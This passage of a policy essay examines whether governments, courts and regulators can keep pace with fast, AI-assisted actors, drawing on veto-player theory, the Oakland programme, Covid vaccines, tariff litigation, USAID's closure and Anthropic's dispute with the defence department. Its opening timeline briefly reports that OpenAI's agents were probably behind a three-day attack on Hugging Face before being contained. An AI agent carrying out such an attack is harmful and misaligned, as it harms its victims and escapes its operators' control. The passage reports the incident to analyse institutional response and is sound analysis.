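| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish reports | 46 |
| 5–11 September | Senator Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | 56–62 |

Nine days is very fast compared with the time any law takes, but the attack lasted only three. The company running the agents did not identify them for over a week. The public learned of the attack quickly because the victim noticed it and spoke up, which other victims may not do.

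The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* names two incidents that happened before this one but came to light after it. One, in May, involved RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and the other was a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The first therefore stayed out of public view for at least six weeks and the second for at least two. Such delays bias the record of known incidents toward those that somebody found quickly.

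Reporting rules are supposed to correct this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). European regulators may pass what they learn to their American counterparts. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the duty to report has important limits, and that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret that duty in light of its purpose.

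Most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, but the main duties on high-risk systems start later. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The law that postponed these duties took effect on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026), six days before the Act's general starting date. If downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, today's leading capabilities will be widely available well before December 2027. But many of the postponed duties concern matters such as AI in hiring, so the delay is weak evidence about society's readiness for cyberattacks.

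### Can institutions use AI to catch up?

Regulators, courts and hospitals can use AI too, but by Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can save at most the time that part takes. For example, an attacker and a regulator might each need twelve months, the attacker to prepare and the regulator to respond, with thinking and writing taking up 90% of the attacker's time but only 25% of the regulator's. The rest of the regulator's time goes on consultation, votes and notice periods. If AI makes the thinking and writing ten times as fast for both, the attacker needs 2.3 months and the regulator 9.3, about four times as long.

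MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. They suggest that governments relax their purchasing rules, arrange confidentiality agreements with AI companies and start training staff. The survey that Alexander cited found that many government employees do use AI regularly, but it did not measure whether permits or inspections came any sooner. An official who drafts a memo in ten minutes may still have to send it to a committee that meets once a month. Similarly, a judge with AI could search a million documents in an afternoon, but the parties must still have time to read the evidence and answer it.

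Institutions could gain more by doing the slow work in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger point that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Liu proposes measures that start once monitoring detects a defined change. If the regulator in the example had finished its consultation and votes beforehand, it could respond in about nine days instead of 9.3 months. But a rule written in advance may not fit the event, and people with a lot at stake will dispute whether the trigger has been reached.

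### Signs that the gap is closing

Liu's paper is about robots and jobs, but its measures of government delay also apply to other harms. It separates the time until a technology's effects become visible, the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, and the time until help reaches the people affected. A response is substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, or delivers money or other material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. By this standard, neither OpenAI's containment of its agents nor a senator's inquiry would have counted as a substantive response to the Hugging Face attack.

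Liu also asks how much of the problem officials can see. In 2024, manufacturers worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, but officials cannot tell from that figure which tasks the robots took over or whether they used general AI models. A government might therefore respond promptly to everything in its statistics and still miss most of what is happening.

Shorter response times would therefore be convincing only if reporting also became more complete. They would also have to fall faster than the time attackers need. A regulator that halves its response time is still slower relative to attackers who cut their preparation time to a quarter. Hospitals would be a good place to measure this. Narayanan and Kapoor already recommend that friendly testers use AI to probe hospitals' defences. If testers returned to the same sample every year, they could record how long they took to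 get in and how long each hospital took to notice and repair the weakness. If the hospitals' times kept falling faster than the testers', the view that institutions respond too slowly would be much weaker.

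## Governments: how many approvals a change needs, and when they fall away

Consultations and votes slow a regulator down because they let other people refuse. How much they slow a capable actor depends on whether refusals are constant in a country's politics or vary with circumstances. The actor has to win every approval if they are constant, but if they vary, it can wait for a time when few people want to refuse, or try to bring one about.

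### Why three players can be stuck

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, distinguishes institutional veto players, such as presidents and legislative chambers, from partisan ones, which are the parties in a governing coalition. A British-style system has a single veto player by his count, while coalition governments and presidential or federal systems have several.

Suppose three veto players have to agree on how strict a building code should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal points are 2, 5 and 8, and each prefers whatever is closest to its own ideal. The present code is at 4. The player at 2 will accept only a looser code and the other two only a stricter one, so nothing can pass. Then an earthquake shows that the code gives no protection, which puts the real status quo at 0. All three now prefer anything between 0 and 4 to the status quo.

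The same three players with the same powers are deadlocked in one case and agree in the other. They cannot move any status quo from 2 to 8. Below 2, the range of changes they can agree on widens as the status quo gets worse. At 1.9, they can agree only on something between 1.9 and 2.1, a change of at most 0.2.

Counting approvals can therefore mislead. Adding a fourth player at 6 would not make change harder, and removing the player at 5 would not make it easier. Without the player at 2, however, the other two could raise the code from 4 to anything below 6. Tsebelis finds that the potential for change depends on both the number of veto players and the distance between them. The potential for change also falls when each player is internally united, presumably because there are then no dissenters to win over.

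A crisis also leaves more than one policy that could pass, and who makes the proposal affects which one does. In the example, the player at 2 would propose 2, and the player at 8 would propose something just under 4. According to the political science site Wikisum, Tsebelis's later work shows that whoever can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer has a considerable advantage, which shrinks as policy becomes more stable. A capable actor that has a bill ready when the earthquake strikes may get much more of what it wants than one that starts drafting afterward. But it needs a veto player to put the bill forward, and it usually can't choose when the crisis happens.

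Real bargains also cover more than one issue. The player at 2 loses one unit if the code rises from 4 to 5, but might accept this in return for something it values more, such as a road in its district. AI could search thousands of packages like this for one that every player prefers to the status quo. This is probably its best chance of getting past a veto without a crisis. It would still have to find out what the players want, which they have reason to hide, and the players would have to trust each other to keep the bargain after the vote.

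### Seventy agreements in Oakland

Needing many agreements can stall a project even when nobody opposes it. In 1966 the US Economic Development Administration promised about $23m for public works in Oakland, California, including an airline hangar and a port terminal, to create jobs for minority workers. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky described the case in *Implementation* (1973). According to O'Toole's summary in *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), Congress had provided the money, local people seemed favourable and there was little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened.

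Pressman and Wildavsky counted some 70 agreements that the programme needed. If each had a 99% chance of being reached and they were independent, the chance of getting all 70 would be 49%. At 95% each, it would be 3%. A 90% chance of completing the programme would have required about a 99.85% chance of reaching each agreement. This makes it surprising that any federal programme works at all, which is roughly the point Pressman and Wildavsky make in their book's subtitle.

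But many federal programmes do work, so something in the calculation must be wrong. The political scientist Elinor Bowen pointed out in 1982 that people who meet a refusal try again. If an agreement has an 80% chance at each try and the tries are independent, the chance of getting it within three tries is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The chance of getting all 70 is then 57%, compared with about one in six million if each official is asked only once:

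| Chance at each try | All 70 with one try each | With up to two tries | With up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% | 99% |
| 80% | 0.00002% | 6% | 57% |

Bowen's other tactics were to package several clearances into one, to build a bandwagon so that early agreements make later ones more likely, and to shrink the policy. Packaging can greatly improve the odds. If the managers combined the 70 agreements into ten packages, each with an 80% chance of approval at each of three tries, their chance of success would be 92%. In practice, a package may be harder to agree to than its parts because it gives each official more to object to.

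Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, reviewed the whole exchange and found no empirical basis for any of the probabilities used in it. He also concluded that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out programmes, and that organisations may need to depend on each other for a programme to succeed. O'Toole notes that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the story afterwards. The 3% and the 57% are therefore best read as showing how sensitive the outcome is to persistence, not as estimates of how often programmes fail.

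Even the failure in Oakland is disputed. The city's mayor, John Reading, complained in a letter to the New York Times that the port credited the terminal and an industrial park with more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them held by minority workers. If he was right, the 70 agreements delayed the programme without stopping it. Nobody seems to have settled how many of those jobs the federal money created.

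### Does AI make persistence cheap?

An AI system might revise an application in an afternoon, when a lawyer used to take a month. Officials won't decide any faster, though, unless their office also uses AI and the law lets them rely on it. If each try has an 80% chance of success and each agreement is allowed up to three tries, the 70 agreements need about 87 tries on average. If each try takes a month to decide and they have to follow one another, the decisions alone would take more than seven years.

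The bigger difficulty is that an official's refusals are often not independent. An official who said no in March because the project breaks a rule will say no in April for the same reason. Suppose 2% of officials are firmly opposed and all the others agree eventually. The chance that none of the 70 is firmly opposed is 0.98⁷⁰, or 24%, and retrying doesn't improve it. If 5% are firmly opposed, the chance is back to 3%. AI would help more by working out why an official refused and changing the project to address the objection, though a change that satisfies one official may lead another to reconsider their approval.

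An actor that moves faster waits less and also has fewer lapsed approvals to win again, provided that officials can keep up with it. Pressman and Wildavsky observed that people have to maintain agreements after reaching them, because officials leave, budgets change and partners lose interest. If an actor collects one agreement a month and each has a 1% chance of lapsing in any later month, about 19 of the 70 will have lapsed at least once by the time it gets the last. An actor that collects ten a month would lose about two on average.

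### Long quiet, then a burst

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that American policy tends to stay almost the same for years and then change a great deal at once. With colleagues, they collected the yearly inflation-adjusted percentage changes in the money Congress made available for dozens of spending categories since 1947. Most changes were tiny and a few were enormous, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would have. Changes more than four standard deviations from the average were far more common than the roughly 1 in 16,000 expected on a bell curve.

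They attribute the pattern to friction. Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at a time, and changing a law takes effort and many people's agreement, so institutions ignore most signals that a policy is out of date. Pressure for change builds until it overcomes this friction, and then a large policy change follows.

The building code shows how this could happen. Suppose it starts at 4 and nobody amends it, but changing conditions steadily make it less effective, by half a point each year. For the first four years, the players cannot agree on any change. For the next two, they could agree on a small one, but it may not be worth the effort. After six years, the code is effectively at 1, and they can agree to raise it to anything up to 3.

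One objection is that a mixture of stable and volatile programmes would produce the same shape without any friction. Pensions grow predictably and disaster relief doesn't, so putting both in one chart gives a tall peak and long tails. Jones and colleagues partly answered this objection by comparing stages of the policy process. As the friction theory predicts, the pattern is more extreme for budgets and laws, which many people have to approve, than for news coverage or congressional hearings.

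AI's effect on this pattern is unclear. If officials used it to monitor many more subjects, they might make moderate corrections more often and face fewer crises. If only lobbyists and companies used it this way, they would mainly be better prepared for the next burst. In neither case could someone seeking change choose when a burst happens.

### How long reviews and rules take

For large projects in the US, the longest wait is often for an environmental impact statement, the fullest kind of review under the National Environmental Policy Act. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees these reviews, examined 1,276 statements from 2010 to 2018 and found that they took 4.5 years on average, with a median of 3.5 years. In 2023 Congress set a two-year limit, which agencies can extend, and the council later reported a median below three years for 2024. Fewer than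 1% of federal decisions covered by the act need a full statement, and most get a much shorter check.

Little of this time was mandatory waiting. Under the council's old regulations, an agency had to wait at least 90 days between publishing a draft and making its decision, which is about 7% of the 3.5-year median. The rest went on studies, drafting, queues and arguments between agencies. AI could in principle shorten much of that work, although some studies, such as surveys of nesting birds, can only be done in certain seasons.

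Federal rules take about as long. In a 2009 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the 16 rules it studied took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. Workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average. These figures are old and cover only rules that agencies finished.

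In 2025, the Interior Department showed how much of the wait for approval was a matter of choice. In April, citing the energy emergency President Trump had declared in January, it adopted procedures for finishing a full impact statement in about 28 days and a shorter assessment in 14. A month later it approved a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. Wind and solar projects did not qualify for the emergency procedures, and in July the department began requiring its top officials to sign off on dozens of steps in approving them.

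AI played no visible part in this. The mine's owner benefited because the government wanted more uranium, and a solar developer with far better lawyers and software would still have faced the extra signatures. A court could still overturn a rushed review, in which case some of the time saved would be lost.

Emergency powers are a general way round vetoes. In their newsletter essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such powers to restrict AI because this bypasses democratic accountability, but they think a sclerotic federal government makes such shortcuts tempting. If they are right, a country with many vetoes may end up with leaders who are practised at avoiding them. Relatedly, Tsebelis uses veto players to predict unstable governments in parliamentary systems and unstable regimes in presidential ones. Using emergency powers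 to seize control also requires many people's cooperation, which is a separate obstacle.

### Covid-19 vaccines: a fast approval

Moderna's vaccine is the best-documented case of a government shortening a long approval on purpose. Before 2020, the fastest vaccine from the laboratory to a licence had been the one for mumps, which took about four years. Moderna took 342 days from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation in the US:

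| Period in 2020 | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January – 16 March | Design, until the first volunteer received a dose | 65 |
| 16 March – 27 July | Early trials, until the start of the large one | 133 |
| 27 July – 30 November | Large trial, until Moderna applied for authorisation | 126 |
| 30 November – 18 December | Final review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 18 |

The US regulator's final review took 18 days, about 5% of the total time. Most of the rest went on vaccine trials, in which researchers had to give people two doses weeks apart and then wait for enough of them to catch the disease. To cut the total to the two months that Amodei considers sufficient, the government would have had to accept less evidence or get it in another way, such as by deliberately infecting volunteers.

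Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that began in May 2020, saved time mainly by running steps in parallel. The government paid for factories, materials and doses during the trials, so that manufacturers could ship vaccines almost immediately after authorisation. Companies overlapped trial phases that normally follow one another, and the FDA studied data as they came in. The government also protected manufacturers from most lawsuits, which removed a reason for companies to refuse. Vaccine designers had a head start from years of research on related coronaviruses, which the 342 days do not include.

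The FDA kept its veto and the steps that produced evidence, even during the worst health crisis in a century. Moderna's trial had about 30,000 participants and Pfizer's about 44,000, and both randomly assigned people to receive the vaccine or a placebo. An outside committee discussed each application in public. The FDA also wanted a median of two months of safety data after the last dose. The White House resisted this requirement in the autumn because it made authorisation before the November election very unlikely. The agency published it anyway, and the White House gave way.

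The government had to spend money on things that might prove useless. By March 2021, its main agency for this work had committed about $19bn to Covid vaccines, according to the Congressional Budget Office. It supported six leading candidates, and one, AstraZeneca's, never received authorisation in the US. Backing several was sensible because if each of six had an independent 40% chance, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. The $19bn was less than 0.1% of a year's US output, but very few companies or individuals could have paid it, and none could have granted themselves protection from lawsuits.

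In the terms of the building code example, the pandemic had put the status quo far below everyone's ideal point. Companies, regulators and both parties in Congress preferred almost any working vaccine to none, and because the government paid, hardly anyone had to lose for others to gain.

### Air traffic control: agreement without change

American air traffic control, an example from AI as Normal Technology, has been slow to modernise, although almost everyone agrees that its equipment is too old. Congress authorised a modernisation programme called NextGen in 2003. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office reported that the Federal Aviation Administration considered 105 of its 138 air traffic systems unsustainable or potentially so.

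People can agree that the old system is bad and still disagree about who should run the new one and who should pay for it. Presidents Clinton and Trump both proposed moving air traffic control out of the agency, in Trump's case to a non-profit corporation funded by fees. Most large airlines supported the 2017 version, but owners of private aircraft feared higher fees, legislators from rural areas feared worse service, and the full House never voted on the bill. Each group wanted a modern system, but some of them preferred the old one to the proposed replacement. Canada made a similar change in 1996 under a majority parliamentary government. That fits Tsebelis's count of veto players, though one comparison can't prove much.

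The work is also hard to run in parallel. Controllers guide aircraft day and night, so engineers cannot switch off the old system to install a new one. Aircraft owners have to buy compatible equipment too. People could die if a replacement radar display fails, a more serious risk than losing the money spent on a failed vaccine candidate. The agency has also depended on yearly budgets for projects that take a decade or more.

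After two decades of slow progress on modernising air traffic control, politicians acted within about six months of a shock. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, and in April controllers handling flights for Newark airport lost radar and radio for about 90 seconds. In July Congress provided $12.5bn for new equipment, and the government aimed to finish the new system by the end of 2028, although old equipment does not by itself explain the collision. Congress did not address who should run the system. The funding was also only the first approval, and the agency now faces a list of contracts, clearances and agreements with local facilities similar to Oakland's.

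AI could speed up parts of that list, for example by translating old software or testing new systems in simulation. It might even have found a fee formula that private pilots could accept in 2017. But $12.5bn from taxpayers made a formula unnecessary for the time being. Federal money had played a similar role for the vaccines. In both cases, the vetoes ended when a shock coincided with a budget large enough that nobody who could refuse had to pay.

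### Testing whether AI wins more approvals

The evidence so far shows that governments remove vetoes when they want to, but there is little evidence on whether AI-backed actors can get past vetoes that governments want to keep. The cleanest test would use routine permits, because they are numerous and fairly similar. A city could offer free AI help to half of its applicants, chosen by lottery, and record how many were approved, how many tries they needed, how long they waited and what concessions they made. If AI help raised first-try approvals from 80% to 90%, a trial with about 200 applications in each group would usually detect the difference. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% would take about 900 in each group.

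Comparing applicants who use AI with those who don't would be much less reliable. Richer firms are more likely to have both good AI and good lawyers, and political favour can matter more than either. Someone studying the uranium industry's use of AI in 2025 might have attributed to the software an effect that came from the emergency procedures. The comparison has to be within the same office, the same type of project and the same few months.

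The advantage AI gives an applicant could also disappear once everyone uses it. If all applicants file better applications and opponents file better objections, each application may be as likely to fail as before, and officials would have more to read. A second trial could give AI to every applicant in some cities and none in others, and measure how many projects each city completes. AI would have weakened the veto only if that total rose without the city changing its rules or hiring more staff.

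National politics has too few cases for a lottery. Better evidence would be a series of major laws passed in ordinary times, under divided government, after AI systems had found bargains that the parties' negotiators had missed. The budget data offer a slower check. If AI reduces friction, very small and very large yearly changes should become less common, and moderate changes more common.

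## Courts and regulators: whether rulings come before the facts are settled

Courts usually hear a case after someone has acted, unlike permit offices, which decide before anyone builds. An actor that moves faster than litigation can therefore make changes that are hard to undo before the court rules, unless a judge orders a halt first. How well legal limits bind such an actor depends on how often judges order a halt in time.

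### The power to freeze a situation

In American federal courts, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days or even hours, which normally lasts up to 14 days. After hearing both sides, the judge can issue a preliminary injunction, which usually lasts until the case ends. A higher court can suspend either order, or an official's decision, by granting a stay, so an appeal can let a blocked action proceed or halt one that was allowed.

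Judges consider four things when somebody asks for a stay: how likely the applicant is to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, whether a stay would hurt the other side, and the public interest. The last two merge when the other side is the government, according to an order by judges in Washington quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The test for a preliminary injunction is very similar. Financial losses often don't count as irreparable, because a court can order repayment later.

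Suppose that closing an agency takes six months and a lawsuit about it takes two years. Without an interim injunction, the agency is gone 18 months before the ruling. Even if the court worked twice as fast, the ruling would come six months too late. An injunction after one month would stop the closure with five months of work left, even if the final ruling took ten years. But if the closure took only three weeks, the same injunction would come too late.

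Five conflicts between the US government and the courts show how much this matters:

| Government action | Date | First court order against it | Final ruling | What a ruling could still undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial codes | June 1933 | Early 1934 | Struck down, May 1935 | Future enforcement only |
| Farm programme | May 1933 | Mid-1935 | Struck down, January 1936 | Some of the taxes |
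| Emergency tariffs | February–April 2025 | 28 May 2025, suspended the next day | Struck down, 20 February 2026 | Most of the payments |
| Closing of USAID | From 20 January 2025 | 7 February 2025 | None before it closed on 1 July 2025 | Unpaid bills for finished work |
| Measures against Anthropic | From 27 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 | Conflicting rulings, August and September 2026 | Most civilian federal business |

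### The New Deal, 1933 to 1937

Franklin Roosevelt signed the National Industrial Recovery Act in June 1933, and his government approved more than 500 codes that set wages, hours and trade practices for whole industries. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in a case about a Brooklyn poultry firm. By then the law had been in force for 710 days and was due to expire in 20 more unless Congress renewed it.

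The farm programme paid farmers to produce less and taxed food processors to cover the cost. Before the Supreme Court struck the programme down, many processors had persuaded judges to let them pay the disputed tax into accounts that the government could not draw on. They got about $200m of this money back. But no ruling could reverse the slaughter of the roughly six million pigs that the government had bought in 1933 to raise prices.

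A dispute about gold shows how hard it can be for a court to undo a policy that has already taken effect. In June 1933 Congress cancelled the clauses in contracts and bonds that promised payment in gold, and the government then devalued the dollar. When the cases reached the Supreme Court in early 1935, enforcing the clauses would have increased the affected debts by 69%. The Court found that Congress had broken its promise to holders of government bonds, but that the bondholder who sued had not shown any loss. Roosevelt had prepared a speech refusing to comply if the Court ruled against the government.

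Lower federal courts were quicker, issuing some 1,600 injunctions in 1935 and 1936 that stopped officials from carrying out acts of Congress. In August 1937 Congress transferred the power to block a federal law as unconstitutional from single judges to panels of three. After another wave of injunctions, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* in June 2025 that injunctions should generally protect only the people who sue.

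In February 1937 Roosevelt also tried to change the Supreme Court itself, proposing to add a justice for each one over 70 who did not retire, up to six. The Senate sent the bill back to committee in July by 70 votes to 20. By then the Court had upheld a state minimum wage, the new federal labour law and Social Security. The threat can't fully explain these rulings, because the justices had voted privately on the minimum wage in December 1936, after his landslide re-election but before he announced the plan. By the middle of 1941 he had appointed seven justices as seats became vacant. The Court had held back a very popular president for about two years, and he eventually got most of what he wanted by staying in office.

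### The tariffs and their refunds

President Trump used a 1977 emergency-powers law to impose tariffs on most of the world in early 2025. The US trade court ruled against them 56 days after he announced the broadest ones, but an appeals court suspended the trade court's order the next day. The government kept collecting the tariffs for almost nine more months, until the Supreme Court held that the law does not authorise tariffs. That suspension probably cost importers far more than any delay in the first ruling.

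The government had collected about $166bn from some 330,000 importers, according to Mondaq's *Relief In Sight*. By early October 2026 it had refunded about $126bn in duties and interest. The trade court estimated that roughly $30bn could stay in the Treasury unless the judges acted, much of it owed to smaller businesses that had neither sued nor filed a claim. The government argues that *CASA* prevents the court from ordering refunds for importers who did not sue (The National Law Review, *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds*). Rogelberg's *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (2026) reports that the court let importers seek refunds as a nationwide class in October, and that their lawyers asked it in November to order automatic refunds.

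The refunds are a good result for a late ruling, and they were possible because customs records show who paid what. Shoppers who paid higher prices cannot claim from the customs agency. The refunds also do not reopen businesses that closed or undo concessions that other countries made under threat of the tariffs.

The ruling also did not end the policy. Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* reports that the administration switched to a 10% worldwide tariff under a different law, which allows such a tariff for only 150 days. The trade court held in May that this tariff was also unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the judgment, and the tariff ran its full term while the appeal was pending. In July the administration moved on to tariffs on 60 economies under a third law, and opponents have challenged those too.

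An actor can therefore stay ahead of the courts with a series of short measures that each expire before the appeal ends. AI could make it easier to find and justify the next legal basis. But only so many laws are suitable, and these substitutes had conditions that the first law, as the president read it, did not. The second tariff had a time limit, and the third set required findings about each economy.

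### USAID and the savings target

On his first day back in office, Trump froze foreign aid for 90 days and created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in practice. Within weeks its staff had taken control of the computer systems and offices of USAID, the agency that ran most American foreign aid.

The courts responded quickly. On 7 February a judge stopped the government from putting about 2,200 USAID employees on leave, but two weeks later he let the government proceed. On 10 March, 49 days after the freeze began, the Secretary of State announced that he had cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes. On 18 March another judge found that Musk's team had probably violated the Constitution in dismantling the agency. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later, and USAID closed on 1 July.

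The aid groups' most concrete victory came in March, when the Supreme Court voted five to four to let stand an order concerning nearly $2bn in payments for work already done. A court could in theory have ordered the government to rebuild USAID, but by the summer its staff had dispersed and many clinics that relied on its grants had closed. Judges tend to avoid orders that would require them to supervise years of rebuilding.

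DOGE was much less successful at its main task of saving money. Musk had spoken of saving $2tn, then $1tn, and in April 2025 he expected $150bn. By October DOGE's website claimed $214bn, about 11% of the original figure. Journalists who checked the claims found large errors. Total federal spending rose by about 4% in the 2025 fiscal year. In November the government's personnel director told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised entity.

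Speed helped where the executive controlled the payment systems, the buildings and the staff's email accounts. But USAID accounted for less than 1% of federal spending. Most of the budget goes on pensions, health care, defence and interest, and cutting those payments by anything close to $2tn would have required Congress to change the law. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $9bn of foreign aid and public broadcasting money, less than half a percent of Musk's first target. DOGE is therefore good evidence that a fast actor can destroy an institution before the courts can stop it, but it gives little reason to think that such an actor can change what the law requires a government to do.

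### Two courts and one AI company

The dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US defence department is close to a natural experiment, because one court suspended the government's measures and another did not. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that military contractors could not do business with it.

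Several agencies blocked Claude that same day, and the Treasury removed it within about a week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). No court could have acted in time to prevent this, but an agency can restore software access much more easily than it can rehire staff who have dispersed.

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March, because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked both the designation before her and Trump's order to the agencies, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported. This was 27 days after the measures began. On 27 August she ruled that most of the measures were illegal, partly because they punished the company for criticising the government. When the government pointed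 out that Anthropic still had its federal contracts, she answered that her injunction was the reason. She also found that officials had shown no harm from complying with it for more than five months.

On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to freeze the designation under the second law. It weighed the financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Defence contractors could still do other business with Anthropic, but JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* notes that they could not use its products in contracts for the defence systems that law covers.

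On 25 September the Washington court upheld this designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but thought the second law did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

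Even if Anthropic wins there, it might not regain the military work. In March the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which would have ended around the start of September. Lin's ruling also lets the department choose another supplier by lawful means. Anthropic kept most of its government business where a judge acted in the first month, but lost access to the covered defence work where judges waited for a full hearing. The comparison is imperfect because the two courts were applying different laws.

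### Why Uber survived and Libra did not

Companies also have to decide whether to act before regulators rule and argue their case afterward. Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in 2010. Regulators ordered it to stop that October, but it dropped "cab" from its name and kept operating. In 2013, California created a new legal category for such companies.

An interim order again kept Uber operating in 2020. In August a Californian judge ordered Uber and its rival Lyft to treat their drivers as employees. Both said they would have to shut down in the state, and an appeals court suspended the order hours before the planned shutdown. In November, after a campaign on which Uber, Lyft and similar companies spent about $200m, voters exempted them from the law behind the judge's order.

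When Facebook announced a digital currency called Libra in June 2019, it promised not to launch until regulators were satisfied. Politicians in the US and Europe objected almost immediately, and by October PayPal, Visa and Mastercard had left the project. Libra changed its name to Diem, moved from Switzerland to the US, and sold its assets in January 2022 without having launched, although no court had ruled against it.

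Facebook might have done no better by not asking regulators first. The messaging company Telegram did not ask, and its digital currency failed faster. Telegram had raised $1.7bn from investors when the US securities regulator obtained a restraining order in October 2019, about three weeks before the launch deadline. It gave up the following May and later agreed to return over $1.2bn. Having many users is not enough to protect a service either. The music-sharing service Napster had tens of millions, but every search went through its own servers, and it went offline in July 2001 after a court ordered it to keep out copyrighted songs.

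Uber benefited partly from facing many weak regulators, one city or state at a time. If it lost in one place, it could use income and publicity from others to keep fighting. Its drivers owned their cars and had little to fear from a transport authority, whereas Libra's partners Visa and PayPal risked trouble with the regulators who supervised their main businesses. Libra also worried central banks, which have far more power than taxi commissions and can usually discourage a bank from joining a project without going to court.

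Uber did lose where the law was clear and officials enforced it. A German court imposed a nationwide ban on its service with unlicensed drivers in 2015, and Uber left Denmark in 2017 after a new taxi law. An AI company is in a similar position to Uber's if it can launch without licensed partners and its customers would quickly miss its product. If it needs banks, hospitals or insurers, its position is closer to Libra's, however good its strategy.

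### Cheaper lawsuits and the same number of judges

Lawyers and people representing themselves already use AI to draft complaints, which it can do in minutes. The best-known evidence of this comes from court decisions about material that AI had invented. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred of these decisions by the end of 2025. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief were fabricated. It refused to award costs to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fabrications before the judges did.

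These cases show that careless AI use makes work for judges, but they are little help in measuring AI's total effect, because careful use goes unnoticed. Judges and their staff make the same mistakes, so courts can save time with AI only if somebody checks its output. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and both later told the Senate that people in their offices had used AI.

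Meanwhile, the number of judges hardly changes. Congress last passed a comprehensive increase in federal judgeships in 1990, and President Biden vetoed a bill for 66 more in December 2024. In the simplest model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and vary in length, a judge who can finish c cases a year and receives a cases a year leaves each one waiting and in progress for an average of

1 / (c − a) years

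If c is 150 and a is 120, this is 12 days. At 135 cases a year it is 24 days, and at 145 it is 73. An increase of about a fifth in filings therefore makes each case take six times as long. (Real lawsuits last much longer because the parties need time as well.)

The tariff refunds show how courts can avoid this. Importers filed more than 4,000 separate lawsuits, but nearly all raised the same legal question, and in July one judge ordered refunds in about 3,700 cases at once. Nobody has shown that AI wrote many of these complaints, but Mondaq calls such filings "fairly mechanical", which makes them well suited to AI drafting. Judges can combine claims like these much more easily than disputes with different facts.

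Cheaper litigation probably helps opponents most when they want money back. An importer won't pay a lawyer $5,000 to recover $3,000, but might sue if the cost fell to $500. The cost of suing matters more since *CASA*, because those who don't sue may get nothing. The National Law Review's *IEEPA Refund Litigation Continues as Importers Consider Individual CIT Filings* says that an individual lawsuit may bring a refund sooner than the class action.

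Opponents can also seek an injunction from more judges. If each of ten judges has an independent 20% chance of granting one, the chance that at least one does is 89%. But an injunction may now protect only the person who obtained it, and one appeals court can suspend several at once. A large company or a government can also use AI to answer every complaint and to send a small regulator more documents than its staff can read.

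If the extra filings do slow the courts down, the delay helps whichever side the interim order favours. Each additional month of litigation would have kept USAID alive if its defenders had kept an injunction in place, but without one the delay helped the government. Courts hear emergency requests ahead of other cases, so longer queues should delay these requests less than final rulings. Cheaper litigation may therefore substantially change who wins money disputes but have little effect on whether judges can stop fast actors before they destroy something.

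### Rules that make the actor wait

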